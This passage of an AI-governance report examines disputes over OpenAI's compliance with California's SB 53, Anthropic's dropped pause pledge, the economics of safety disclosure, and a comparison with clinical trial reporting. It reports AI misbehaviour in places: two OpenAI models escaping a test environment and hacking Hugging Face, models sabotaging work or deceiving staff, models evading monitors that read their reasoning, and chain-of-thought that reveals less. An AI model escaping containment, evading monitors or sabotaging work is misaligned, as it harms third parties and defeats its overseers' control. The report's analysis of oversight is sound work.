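OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the risks and required safeguards for each level of dangerous capability. A model that reaches High for cybersecurity needs safeguards against misuse by outsiders. For "large-scale internal deployment", the framework also requires safeguards against misalignment, which are meant to catch a model that acts against its developer's intentions, for example by deceiving staff or sabotaging research. The Midas Project said OpenAI classified GPT-5.3-Codex as High without putting the misalignment safeguards in place.

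OpenAI had already addressed this objection in a note in the system card. The note said that the company had "recently realized" the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. A spokesperson said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability in proxy tests and that internal experts agreed. The company said it was "confident" that it had complied with SB 53 (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

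The framework's text supports the Midas Project's reading. For cybersecurity, it mentions long-range autonomy in the column that describes the risk, but the column that lists the required safeguards does not make it a condition. A separate entry for long-range autonomy proposes requiring a report on misalignment safeguards if a model with this ability reaches High in any main category. On OpenAI's reading, the cybersecurity requirement would largely repeat that entry.

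Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. Gallagher says that Mowshowitz and former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler reached the same conclusion. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a LessWrong post from before the dispute, gives OpenAI some support because its reading of the rule, which matches the Midas Project's, is qualified with the word "probably".

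Even if OpenAI's reading is correct, its defence depends on the model lacking long-range autonomy. OpenAI acknowledged in the card that it had no robust tests for this ability and relied on proxies such as TerminalBench, a set of tasks that a model carries out by typing commands into a computer. The other evidence in the card is mixed. OpenAI wrote that the simulated network attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and CAISI, the US government's testing centre, found that the model was still producing new results after tens of hours of work. But the model solved none of Irregular's challenges in planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks.

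OpenAI also treated uncertainty about the model's cyber capability differently from uncertainty about its long-range autonomy. It gave the model a High cyber rating because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level. It could not firmly rule out long-range autonomy either, but it assumed that the model was below the relevant level.

OpenAI did have some protection in place. It had been monitoring its internal use of such models for five months, and said the results suggested a low propensity for misalignment. Apollo Research also found low rates of covert deception, although the model was better at sabotage than earlier ones. But OpenAI's monitoring reviewed the model's actions after the fact, so it could not stop harm as it happened. OpenAI acknowledged that this would not be adequate for the safeguards report its framework describes, so if the framework required full safeguards,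 the company did not have them.

According to Nolan, the Midas Project complains that safeguards were missing when GPT-5.3-Codex was released. But the framework requires them for large-scale use inside the company, which may have begun before the public launch. OpenAI did not disclose how widely its staff used the model, so the state would need internal records to establish whether and when the requirement applied.

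OpenAI could have avoided much of the dispute by changing its framework before releasing the model, as SB 53 allows. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because the law requires companies to do little more than follow a plan they choose themselves.

A court might still find it hard to hold OpenAI to the framework. Four months before the dispute, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) analysed its wording and reached the conclusion stated in the title of their paper, *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*. The more discretion a framework gives the company, the harder it is to prove a breach.

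This question came up again in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a closed testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Some experts again doubted whether OpenAI had properly implemented its safeguards for internal use, Fortune reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026). The incident makes the risk behind the rule easier to take seriously, though it doesn't settle the argument about GPT-5.3-Codex. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that in August OpenAI was rewriting the framework and had introduced monitoring with a computing overhead of about 20%.

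The public could debate this only because OpenAI had published the High rating and described the limits of its monitoring. The second complaint, by contrast, was about an assessment that the Midas Project could not find in the system cards.

### The missing risk tiers

In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and designated it the safety framework that SB 53 requires. It covers four categories of risk, with up to three capability tiers in each. In September, the Midas Project pointed out that OpenAI had not assigned tiers in the cards for its next major releases: the GPT-5.6 preview in June, the full GPT-5.6 release in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. The group called these omissions violations of the law, according to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026).

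OpenAI did rate the models, but under its older Preparedness Framework. For cybersecurity and for biological and chemical weapons, the definitions in the two documents are almost the same, so readers can convert ratings from one to the other. The table converts the ratings for GPT-6.2 Astra that EconoTimes reported in November.

| Category in the Governance Framework | Tiers | Closest Preparedness rating | What the rating implies for GPT-6.2 Astra |
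|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | 1 to 3 | High matches tier 2, Critical matches tier 3 | Tier 3 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | 1 to 3 | Same, for biological and chemical risks | Tier 2 for biological and chemical risks |
| Harmful manipulation | None defined | None | Nothing |
| Loss of control | 1 to 3, partly exploratory | None; AI self-improvement overlaps | No clear tier |

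Readers therefore lose little in the first two categories. When OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced on 1 September that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, anyone with both documents could work out that this meant tier 3. OpenAI could not have assigned a tier for harmful manipulation because it had not defined any. It considers that category exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may handle the risk better than testing beforehand.

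The serious omission is loss of control, which OpenAI defines as the inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. A tier 2 model can do the work of a human expert on long, complex tasks and reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its reasoning. A tier 3 model outperforms the best experts at most complex projects, and monitoring can no longer rule out that it is evading human control. The Preparedness rating for AI self-improvement measures how much a model speeds up research, so a High rating does not show whether the model can evade its monitors.

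OpenAI's cards do contain evidence on this subject. The contents list of the GPT-6 Astra card shows long sections on whether the model obeys restrictions, deceives users and evades monitors. On 9 September, OpenAI added a warning that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". Forlini therefore overstates the case in saying that no section of the cards corresponds to any of the four categories. But the card is incomplete on one point, because it doesn't say which tier OpenAI decided the model belongs in, and readers can't tell from the results.

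It is less clear whether OpenAI broke a promise. Its Governance Framework does not explicitly commit it to publishing a tier for every model. OpenAI says it estimates risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and publishes "details" of its assessments in system cards "or in other reporting". The company could reasonably argue that the ratings and alignment results are such details.

The legal duty is harder to avoid. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a summary of the catastrophic risk assessments it carries out under its framework, along with the results. OpenAI says in the Governance Framework that it estimates the severity and probability of loss-of-control risks and records the results in a model report, which it equates with the transparency report that California requires. OpenAI therefore owed the public a summary if it assessed GPT-6 Astra for loss of control,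 and it seems to have departed from its framework if it did not. It could still argue that the alignment sections are the summary, and the law sets no minimum length or format that would settle the matter.

OpenAI told Forlini that it was confident in its compliance. It described the Preparedness Framework as "the foundation" of its approach to serious risks and said that the Governance Framework explains how its practices align with specific regulations. It had described the relationship similarly when it published the Governance Framework, the newer of the two. That relationship explains why OpenAI's cards use the older ratings, but not why they leave out the loss-of-control tier. A table with one row for each category would have addressed most of the complaint.

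The claim about the June preview is weaker than the other two. OpenAI gave that version only to selected partners and said it would continue testing during the preview. SB 53 exempts access that is mainly for developing or evaluating a model, so OpenAI might not have been required to publish a report at that stage. OpenAI could not make the same argument about the public release in July.

Later cards have kept the same structure. The contents list of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 card (17 November) divides the capability tests into biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, and Mowshowitz's review uses the same three headings. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (OpenAI, 7 October 2026) and OpenAI's addendum for GPT-6.1 Terra (26 October) both have sections on alignment. The main capability sections of the GPT-6.2 card have no heading for the missing tiers, but it is unclear whether any of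 these cards gives a tier elsewhere.

### One framework for the law and another for the company

Anthropic separated its legal compliance document from its voluntary policy before OpenAI did. It had supported SB 53, and its Responsible Scaling Policy was already one of the most detailed frameworks in the industry. But shortly before the law took effect, it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the legal requirement, while the Responsible Scaling Policy remained voluntary. Gallagher describes the new document as "significantly thinner", with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached.

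California can fine a large developer for breaking the framework it has adopted under SB 53. But if Anthropic breaks a promise that appears only in its voluntary policy, the state would need another basis for a case, such as a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk.

Gallagher does not give Anthropic's reasons for separating the two documents, but she does report its reasons for a related decision. In February 2026, version 3.0 of the voluntary policy dropped the commitment to pause development if the company could not meet its safety thresholds. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said that policy had created "enormous" pressure to find that models lacked dangerous capabilities, because finding otherwise could force Anthropic to slow down while competitors kept going. He did not think the company had made unreasonable decisions under this pressure. The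 possibility of fines would presumably have increased the pressure, which may be one reason to keep strict commitments out of a legal document.

OpenAI has explained its own split more directly. It wants the Preparedness Framework to be able to go beyond the law, define catastrophic risk differently and cover models below the legal computing threshold. These reasons are sensible, because a company might stop experimenting with its safety policy if it had to treat every experiment as a legal duty.

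OpenAI's legally required Governance Framework has weaker consequences than its voluntary Preparedness Framework. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI must halt development of a model that reaches the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. The Governance Framework defines tier 3 for cybersecurity in nearly the same words but doesn't require OpenAI to halt development. OpenAI promises only not to deploy a model if it judges the remaining risk to be above an "acceptable" level. It says only that it tailors safeguards to the model and how people will use it, although Forlini describes the document as having different safeguards for each tier.

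In other respects the Governance Framework is broader. The Preparedness Framework focuses on harm to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, while the newer Governance Framework uses SB 53's much lower thresholds of 50 deaths or $1 billion. It also adds manipulation and loss of control as full categories. OpenAI has therefore accepted legal duties over a wider range of risks, but has left more of its specific promises about safeguards in the voluntary Preparedness Framework.

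Gallagher argues that if the company with the strongest reputation for safety responds to the law by committing to as little as possible, others will follow. She works for the Midas Project, which campaigns for stricter rules, but OpenAI's framework of May 2026 is consistent with part of her prediction. She also thinks an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed its compliance framework, because Anthropic designed it to be easy to follow. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, but an audit would reveal little if the framework contained few substantive commitments.

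The main benefit of making the fuller policy legally binding would have been that Anthropic had to follow its detailed published rules, or risk a penalty, until it revised them. It could still have dropped its commitment to pause, provided it published the change and a justification within 30 days.

The split also makes system cards harder to use as evidence of legal compliance. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.2 reports dangerous-capability tests under the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's cards use the Preparedness Framework. Readers may learn more from these fuller policies than from a short compliance summary, but they have to work out whether the results cover everything in the legal framework. They cannot work this out for OpenAI's coverage of loss-of-control risk.

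### Enforcement so far

California has not publicly announced any penalty or lawsuit over a missing or incomplete safety report. When Nolan asked about GPT-5.3-Codex in February, the attorney general's office said it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation. The office may be investigating privately, so the state's silence is not evidence that it agrees with OpenAI.

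The known investigation by the California Attorney General's Office concerns the Hugging Face incident. The office opened it in September 2026 and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of the month. Its announcement, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), describes an inquiry into incidents resulting from the operation of OpenAI's models. According to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, the subpoena seeks more information about the security of the models and the risks they pose. Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks* likewise describes an investigation into cybersecurity risks. None of these accounts mentions the missing tiers.

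Attorney General Rob Bonta's office said it was also monitoring the industry's compliance with California law. At the end of September, Bonta said his team was "looking very closely" at OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng, 2026, *Rob Bonta*). Duball also mentions reports of a Federal Trade Commission inquiry into OpenAI and other developers, but a federal inquiry could not enforce SB 53.

The Hugging Face investigation could still produce evidence about disclosure, because a subpoena can cover unpublished internal records. If investigators obtain OpenAI's assessments of its models, they could check whether the company assessed loss of control and what safeguards it used internally. Nothing public shows that they have asked for these assessments.

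The state said the hack did not meet SB 53's threshold for a mandatory incident report, according to Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, said Governor Newsom should have accepted Wiener's earlier, stricter bill, which Newsom vetoed in 2024.

In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against a year earlier. It wanted the law to require companies to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to improve security throughout development. In Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, Darren Kimura, who runs an AI software company, said that such rules could both be necessary and protect OpenAI from smaller competitors that would struggle to pay for them. As the article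 describes them, OpenAI's proposals would not change what companies have to publish about a new model, so they would not resolve the dispute over the tiers.

If California penalised OpenAI for the three releases the Midas Project named, and counted each as one violation, the maximum penalty would be $3 million. Gallagher considers penalties of this size a weak deterrent for a company that investors valued at $730 billion in early 2026. A public finding that OpenAI had broken the law could matter more, because it would settle what a transparency report has to contain and give other developers a precedent.

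The European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It is unclear whether it has opened a case over a model report. Campaigners also have less information there, because the public may get only a summary. OpenAI's Governance Framework also serves as the public summary of its European safety framework, but the code of practice requires the company to give the AI Office a full account of its risk assessments. European regulators may therefore already have the loss-of-control assessment that readers in California cannot find.

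## Why do companies publish without being forced, and why does it slip?

OpenAI published a system card for GPT-4 in March 2023, months before the White House asked companies to promise such reports. Economists' standard explanation for this kind of behaviour is that if customers assume the worst about a company that says nothing, a company with anything good to report will report it. In its pure form, the theory predicts that almost every developer will publish, and its assumptions help explain why some don't.

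### The theory that silence looks like bad news

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom set out the argument in separate papers in 1981. Both considered a seller who knows more about a product than the buyer does. The seller can keep quiet but cannot lie, because the buyer can check any claim.

Suppose buyers at first assume that any company that publishes nothing is of average safety. Companies that are safer than average gain by publishing, so they do. Only companies below the average are now silent, so buyers lower their opinion of them. The safest of these then gain by publishing too, which lowers the average of the rest again. This continues until only the worst company has nothing to gain from publishing.

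A small example shows what happens when publishing has a cost. Safety quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and each company earns an amount equal to the quality buyers think it has. Publishing costs 0.2 in the same units. A company with quality *q* therefore gets *q* − 0.2 if it publishes. If it stays silent, it gets the average quality of all the silent companies. When every company below some cut-off *c* is silent, that average is *c*/2, because quality is spread evenly. A company exactly at the cut-off does equally well either way:

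*c* − 0.2 = *c*/2, so *c* = 0.4

Companies below 0.4 stay silent, and buyers correctly assume that their average quality is 0.2. A company at 0.5 gets 0.3 by publishing, which is more than the 0.2 it would get by staying silent. A company at 0.3 would get only 0.1 by publishing, so it stays silent even though it is safer than buyers assume. If publishing were free, the equation would be *c* = *c*/2, so the cut-off would be zero and every company would publish.

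Now suppose half the audience doesn't notice that a report is missing and assumes average quality, 0.5. The other half reasons as before. A silent company gets half of *c*/2 plus half of 0.5, or *c*/4 + 0.25. The cut-off becomes:

*c* − 0.2 = *c*/4 + 0.25, so 0.75*c* = 0.45 and *c* = 0.6

The share of companies that don't publish rises from 40% to 60%, although the companies and the cost of publishing stay the same. The table gives the cut-off for other combinations.

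| Share of the audience that ignores silence | Publishing is free | Publishing costs 0.1 | Publishing costs 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Half | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.6 |
| All | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

In this model, a fine for silence lowers the cut-off, but companies weigh the fine by their chance of having to pay it, so a large fine that no company expects to pay has no effect. If everyone in the audience is attentive and publishing costs 0.2, an expected fine of 0.1 halves the cut-off to 0.2, and an expected fine of 0.2 makes every company publish. If half the audience is inattentive, every company publishes only if the expected fine is at least 0.45.

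### How well AI fits the theory

Few people notice when a system card is missing. Journalists noticed that Gemini 2.5 Pro had no safety report, and campaigners and lawmakers later took up the case. Mahajan found out about GPT-5.2 Pro only because he had run a biology test on the wrong version. Most people who use a chatbot probably never look for its system card, so a developer's position is closer to the lower rows of the table than to the top one. The few who do look may have disproportionate influence, since they include regulators, business customers and possible recruits. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute told Axios that its survey of companies was "already having an impact in internal discussions".

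Even attentive customers may not care much about risks that fall mostly on other people. The theory assumes that the buyer suffers if the product is bad, but if a model helps a stranger make a weapon, most of the victims never bought it. A customer has good reason to want a model that doesn't leak company data but much less reason to pay extra for thorough weapons tests, and some customers would pay for fewer safeguards.

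Judging by the Commerce Department's estimate for its confidential survey, writing a report costs little for companies of this size. A long system card must take more work than the survey, but specialists' time in the weeks before a launch is scarcer than money. Holden Karnofsky, who led the latest revision of Anthropic's safety policy, worked on a report in May 2025 about the company's safeguards. In Karnofsky (2026), *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he recalls that staff had to gather information from many sources, though the work also showed them where their safeguards were weakest. He worries that such policies take safety staff away from more important work.

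Waiting for a report can also delay a launch, which gives competitors more time. A company that launches first and publishes the report three weeks late still gets credit from everyone who looks for it afterwards. The theory only covers whether a company publishes, so it gives little reason to expect reports on release day.

Outsiders can check only some of what a system card contains. Anyone with access to a released model can repeat a public benchmark, but not a test on a version without safeguards. The theory also assumes that a company knows how good its product is, and AI developers often don't know how dangerous a model is. When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of its policy, it wrote that its capability thresholds had turned out to be "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that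 the risk was low, but the results weren't strong evidence that the risk was high either. Anthropic then supported a long laboratory trial, and its results were still ambiguous. By the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available.

When a company publishes nothing, readers can't tell whether it found a danger, got inconclusive results, or ran no tests, so they have no firm basis for assuming the worst.

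Outside reviewers could help with verification, but a company takes a risk by letting them in. Under version 3.0, Anthropic must get external reviews of its risk reports only under certain conditions, which its models had not yet met in February 2026. Karnofsky explains that a reviewer sees highly sensitive information and has the credibility to criticise the company in public. The company has "relatively little recourse" against unreasonable criticism, because it can't publish the details that would refute it. Independent reviewers are also hard to find, because many Anthropic employees have friends in AI safety organisations and could become major donors to them. Anthropic was nonetheless running reviews voluntarily, and Karnofsky thought the threshold for requiring them should ideally be lower.

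Legal risk gives companies another reason to say less. The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex relied on OpenAI's own card, and a vaguer card would have given the group less evidence. California's exemption for good-faith statements should reassure a company that makes an honest mistake, but it does not remove the risk of a fine for breaking a detailed framework. Anthropic has kept its more detailed policy separate from its legal compliance document.

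### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the best-documented case of commercial pressure on a safety pledge. Under the policy, adopted in September 2023, Anthropic committed to adding stricter safeguards if a model reached a certain level of dangerous capability. The policy implied that the company would pause if it couldn't add them. Karnofsky had helped METR develop the idea that year. He thought such a policy could work even if it could be broken, because a company would work hard to avoid the embarrassment of falling short of its own published standard.

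Anthropic's policy required it to make its models resistant to jailbreaks by people seeking chemical or biological weapons. Largely because of this requirement, researchers prioritized classifiers, programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers. Other departments had to run the classifiers cheaply, handle complaints when they blocked harmless requests, and get partner companies to use them too. Anthropic activated these safeguards in May 2025, and Karnofsky believes it would not have reached the same level of protection without something like the policy.

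The next level was much harder. People at Anthropic generally understood it to require protecting the model weights from government-backed hackers. The research organisation RAND had described the highest such standard as "currently not possible". Yet Anthropic's leaders thought their models had a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant capabilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have the safeguards ready in time without pausing development, potentially for years, or slowing it just as much.

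This meant that honestly finding dangerous capabilities in a model would have serious consequences for the company, which explains the pressure Karnofsky described to find that models lacked them. He also felt pressure to declare that safeguards were on track. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research institute GovAI, notes that this incentive could give a misleading picture of the risk.

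To add a cost like this to the worked example, suppose a company that reveals a quality below 0.5 also has to pause, at an extra cost of 0.3. Companies between 0.4 and 0.5 used to publish, but now they do better by staying silent, so the cut-off rises to 0.5. In the example, companies therefore hide exactly the results that would trigger the pause, even though the pledge to pause was supposed to make them safer. Real evidence is ambiguous, so a real company can also publish a report that gives the more comfortable reading of its results.

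On 24 February 2026, Anthropic removed its implied commitment to pause unilaterally. The measures it had tied to higher capability levels became recommendations for the whole industry, separate from its own plans. Anthropic now publishes its own goals in a "Frontier Safety Roadmap", describes them as "nonbinding but publicly-declared", and promises to grade its progress. It also committed to publishing risk reports every three to six months. These cover models it uses only internally and must discuss any gap between its safeguards and its industry recommendations.

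The revision therefore weakened Anthropic's promises about conduct but added to its promises about disclosure. Karnofsky expects the new reports to be easier to write honestly, because a bad result no longer obliges the company to stop. The example makes that plausible. But he concedes that nothing in the policy's text forces the reports to be good. He relies on outsiders to compare companies' reports and put pressure on companies with weaker ones, and thinks the strength of that pressure depends on how worried people are about AI.

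Many readers objected. In the LessWrong comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic recalled more than a dozen occasions when Anthropic employees had described the policy as binding, and another wrote that people had made career decisions because of it. Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specifics about who promised what, and that the policy had always allowed for revision. METR's original proposal had suggested an escape clause for companies whose competitors rushed ahead. His critics answered that a policy the company can change at any time is not a commitment. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treated the change as a matter of trust and noted that Karnofsky had not been at Anthropic when the company made the original commitments.

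Karnofsky works for Anthropic and led the change he defends, so he isn't neutral. His description of the pressure is still credible because it doesn't flatter the company. His claim that Anthropic made no unreasonable decisions under that pressure is harder to accept on his word, because outsiders can't see the decisions it rejected.

Other evidence points to the same pressure. Gallagher reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the company couldn't make commitments on its own while competitors were "blazing ahead". She also cites Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who predicted in July 2024 that investors and suppliers of computing power would not tolerate safety promises that reduced their returns, and that companies would drop the promises when they became inconvenient. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers later found weaker pause commitments at OpenAI, Google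 DeepMind and Meta too.

### Why some companies publish unflattering results

Commercial pressure can't be the whole explanation, because some companies publish far more than they have to. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, published in spring 2025, was 122 pages long, though no American law required any of it. OpenAI disclosed how quickly British testers had found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.3-Codex. By then California required OpenAI to publish a summary of its risk assessments, but not that detail.

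The theory explains part of this. A company that thinks it is safer than its competitors gains from a comparison, and admitting some faults makes its favourable claims more believable. Some unflattering results also do a company little harm, because they support its decision to release a model. For example, the flaws Anthropic reported in Claude Fable 5.2's scientific judgment were a reason to believe that the model had not reached the second biology threshold. OpenAI's Critical rating for GPT-6 Astra is stronger evidence of candour, since it meant the model needed more safeguards, although it also advertised what the model could do.

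Karnofsky puts more weight on a company's employees. He says some take a safety policy seriously and produce good work in its spirit, and other companies then feel pressure to match the parts outsiders can see. Publishing also creates a habit. Since the May 2025 report, when Anthropic staff have discussed loosening a safeguard, someone has often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next update.

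A company's reports may depend on a few committed employees and on managers who give them time. That would help explain why disclosure records differ so much between companies with similar products. The employees' commitment and the managers' support can both change without announcement, so outsiders can't count on them.

### Clinical trials before and after a reporting law

Medicine has a much longer record of what happens when a law replaces voluntary disclosure. Drug companies and universities used to decide whether to publish clinical trial results. In 2007 the US Congress passed the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act, which requires the sponsors of many trials to post results on a public registry, ClinicalTrials.gov. The usual deadline is one year after researchers take the last measurement of the main outcome. A rule that took effect in January 2017 clarified which trials the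 law covers. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can fine sponsors that don't comply more than $10,000 a day.

Two studies used the FDA's files on new drugs to compare trials from before and after the law. The files list trials whether or not anyone published them, so the researchers could count the unpublished ones. *Association of the FDA Amendment Act with trial registration* (Phillips, Desai and colleagues, 2017) examined 183 trials of drugs for heart disease and diabetes. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* (Zou, Becker and colleagues, 2018) examined 142 trials of drugs for neurological and psychiatric conditions.

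Before the law, unpublished trials often did have bad results. In the heart and diabetes group, companies published 95% of the trials that FDA reviewers considered positive, but only 68% of the others. Doctors could not respond as the theory predicts, because they often didn't know that a trial existed. After the law, companies published 97% of the positive trials and all seven of the others. The published accounts also became more accurate. The share that presented a more favourable result than the FDA's reviewer had found fell from 16% to 3%.

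The share of trials with results on the registry rose even more, but that increase exaggerates the law's effect. ClinicalTrials.gov began accepting results only in 2008, according to *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities*, so sponsors of earlier trials could not have posted results before then. Medical journals had also started to require registration in 2005. Both studies cover only drugs that the FDA approved, whose makers were already dealing closely with the regulator.

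Compliance looks much worse across all the trials the law covers. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre's *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* identified 4,209 trials that were due to report under the clarified rule by September 2019. Sponsors had posted results on time for 40.9% of them, and for 63.8% including late results. The on-time share had not improved since July 2018.

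| Period | Trials | Results on the registry |
|---|---|---|
| Before the 2007 law | Approved neurological and psychiatric drugs | 10% |
| Before the 2007 law | Approved heart and diabetes drugs | 28% |
| After the law | Approved neurological and psychiatric drugs | 100% |
| After the law | Approved heart and diabetes drugs | 90% |
| After the law, before the 2017 rule | Trials the law probably covered | 13.4% on time, 38.3% at any time |
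| After the 2017 rule, as of September 2019 | All identifiable trials due to report | 40.9% on time, 63.8% at any time |
| Early 2026 | Trials the law very probably covers | 70.4% at any time |

The figures of 13.4% and 38.3% come from an earlier study that DeVito and colleagues cite. That study unavoidably included some trials the law didn't cover, so the rise to 40.9% partly reflects better counting. The 2026 figure comes from the FDA's internal analysis, which may have selected trials differently. The data are therefore better evidence that many sponsors ignored the law than of how fast compliance improved.

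DeVito and colleagues found no public record of fines or other enforcement under the 2017 rule, and estimated that the FDA could have collected more than $4 billion in fines. An FDA analyst told them in 2018 that the agency's goal was "voluntary compliance", and it has kept to that approach. The agency agreed to publish its preliminary warnings but refused a petition to impose fines, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*. FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't* says that as of April 2026 the agency had sent 232 preliminary warnings since 2013 and eight formal notices since 2021. FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page on penalties listed no fine for any of the eight notices.

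On 30 March 2026, the FDA sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about over 3,000 trials. According to the campaign group TranspariMED, this was probably the first time the agency had contacted most of these institutions about their duty to report trial data. Two more companies received noncompliance letters in October (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*).

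The law had some effect even without fines. DeVito and colleagues found that sponsors posted many more results as the deadline approached, and the median trial reported only 59 days late. Large, experienced sponsors did far better than small ones, and industry did better than universities. US government trials had the worst record, with 31.4% reported on time. This suggests that many sponsors lacked the staff and procedures to report, and were not necessarily hiding anything. But overdue industry trials were more likely than other overdue trials to stay unreported.

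### Where the comparison with AI fails

Frontier developers resemble large drug companies more than the average trial sponsor. There are only a few of them, they have plenty of money and lawyers, and each major launch attracts attention, so a missing safety report for a flagship model is much easier to notice than one unreported trial among thousands. Based on this alone, an AI disclosure law should result in more than 41% of reports being published on time.

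In other ways, trials are easier to police than AI safety tests. Sponsors have to register a trial within 21 days of enrolling the first patient, so outsiders know which results to expect and when. DeVito and colleagues used the registry to build a public website that tracks every overdue trial and updates daily. AI developers don't register their safety tests in advance, so outsiders can see that a model has no report, but not that a company ran ten tests and published eight. The registry also has standard fields for results, whereas a developer can describe a biology test however it likes.

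A company can't sell a new drug in the United States until the FDA has reviewed its trials, so an unpublished result may still have reached someone with the power to act on it. California has no power to approve AI models before release, and if a developer doesn't publish a safety report, the state may have no equivalent evidence. Delay also matters more for AI. A trial result posted two months late can still inform prescriptions for years, but by the time a safety report is two months late, millions of people may have used the model and its developer may have released a stronger one.

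## What have regulators and researchers lost?

The clearest loss is the US Commerce Department's power to demand some information about new models before launch. A government needs such information if it wants to act before millions of people are using a model. The department had this power for about a year, but since January 2025 it has had only what companies agree to share. Most of the other information that regulators and researchers lack was never available to them, so bringing back the federal order that granted this power would not supply it.

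| Information | Who could use it, and for which decision | Who had it before 2025 | Who can see it in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test results before release | Governments, to ask for safeguards or a delay | Commerce, in confidence, for about a year | US government testers, if the company agrees |
| Training plans and computing power | Governments, to prepare for stronger models; researchers, to estimate the pace of progress | Commerce, in confidence; the public, in part | No known US programme collects them; METR saw some of Anthropic's data |
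| Models in internal deployment | Governments, to judge risks that arise before any launch | Almost nobody outside the company | California, in confidential summaries; some outside assessors; readers of Anthropic's risk reports |
| Evaluation methods | Researchers, to compare models; regulators, to check a company's verdict | The public, in part | The public, still in part; the EU's AI Office and some assessors, in more detail |
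| Outside testers' findings | Customers and governments, to check the company's account | The public, mostly in the company's summaries | The public, also in some testers' own reports, with redactions |
| Incidents | Other developers, to fix the same fault; regulators, to investigate | Whoever the company told | California and the AI Office, if the harm is serious enough; the public, if the company chooses or outsiders find out |

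### What the government lost and what nobody had

Voluntary testing by CAISI, the government's testing centre, partly replaces the results that companies once had to send. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues expect many governments to want confidence that a developer has tested a model properly before they allow its release. CAISI can provide that confidence only for developers that take part.

No known programme has replaced the advance notice of training runs. An agency that knew about an unusually large run could have hired testers in time or warned the operators of vulnerable computer systems. No public evidence shows that Commerce ever used the notices this way, so it may have lost only the option to do so.

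Researchers have lost less than regulators, though some developers no longer publish details of their training hardware and data. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes computing and training information as commercially sensitive and says other safety information could help malicious actors. Those reasons would apply with or without a federal reporting duty.

Outside testers' findings have always reached the public mainly through the companies. OpenAI has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. In its response to a Future of Life Institute survey (2025), OpenAI listed the American and British government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs among its testers, and said it reported their findings "where possible and relevant". A reader of the o3 system card therefore couldn't tell whether a tester had found something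 that OpenAI considered irrelevant.

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and testers read this "chain of thought" for signs of misbehaviour. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought reveals substantially less about potential misbehaviour. This recent loss is not due to secrecy, since OpenAI itself and any tester with full access to the model's reasoning also learn less from it.

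### A comparison researchers cannot make

Google and Anthropic both used the Virology Capabilities Test to assess how much Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 could help someone troubleshoot laboratory work with viruses. But Google, unlike Anthropic, did not report its model's safeguards and tools. If Gemini scored lower, a biosecurity researcher could not tell whether it had less knowledge, refused more often or had fewer tools. No statistical method can separate these explanations without the missing details.

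Rerunning the test on both public models under identical conditions would show how helpful they are with their safeguards in place, but not how much either could help someone who got past those safeguards.

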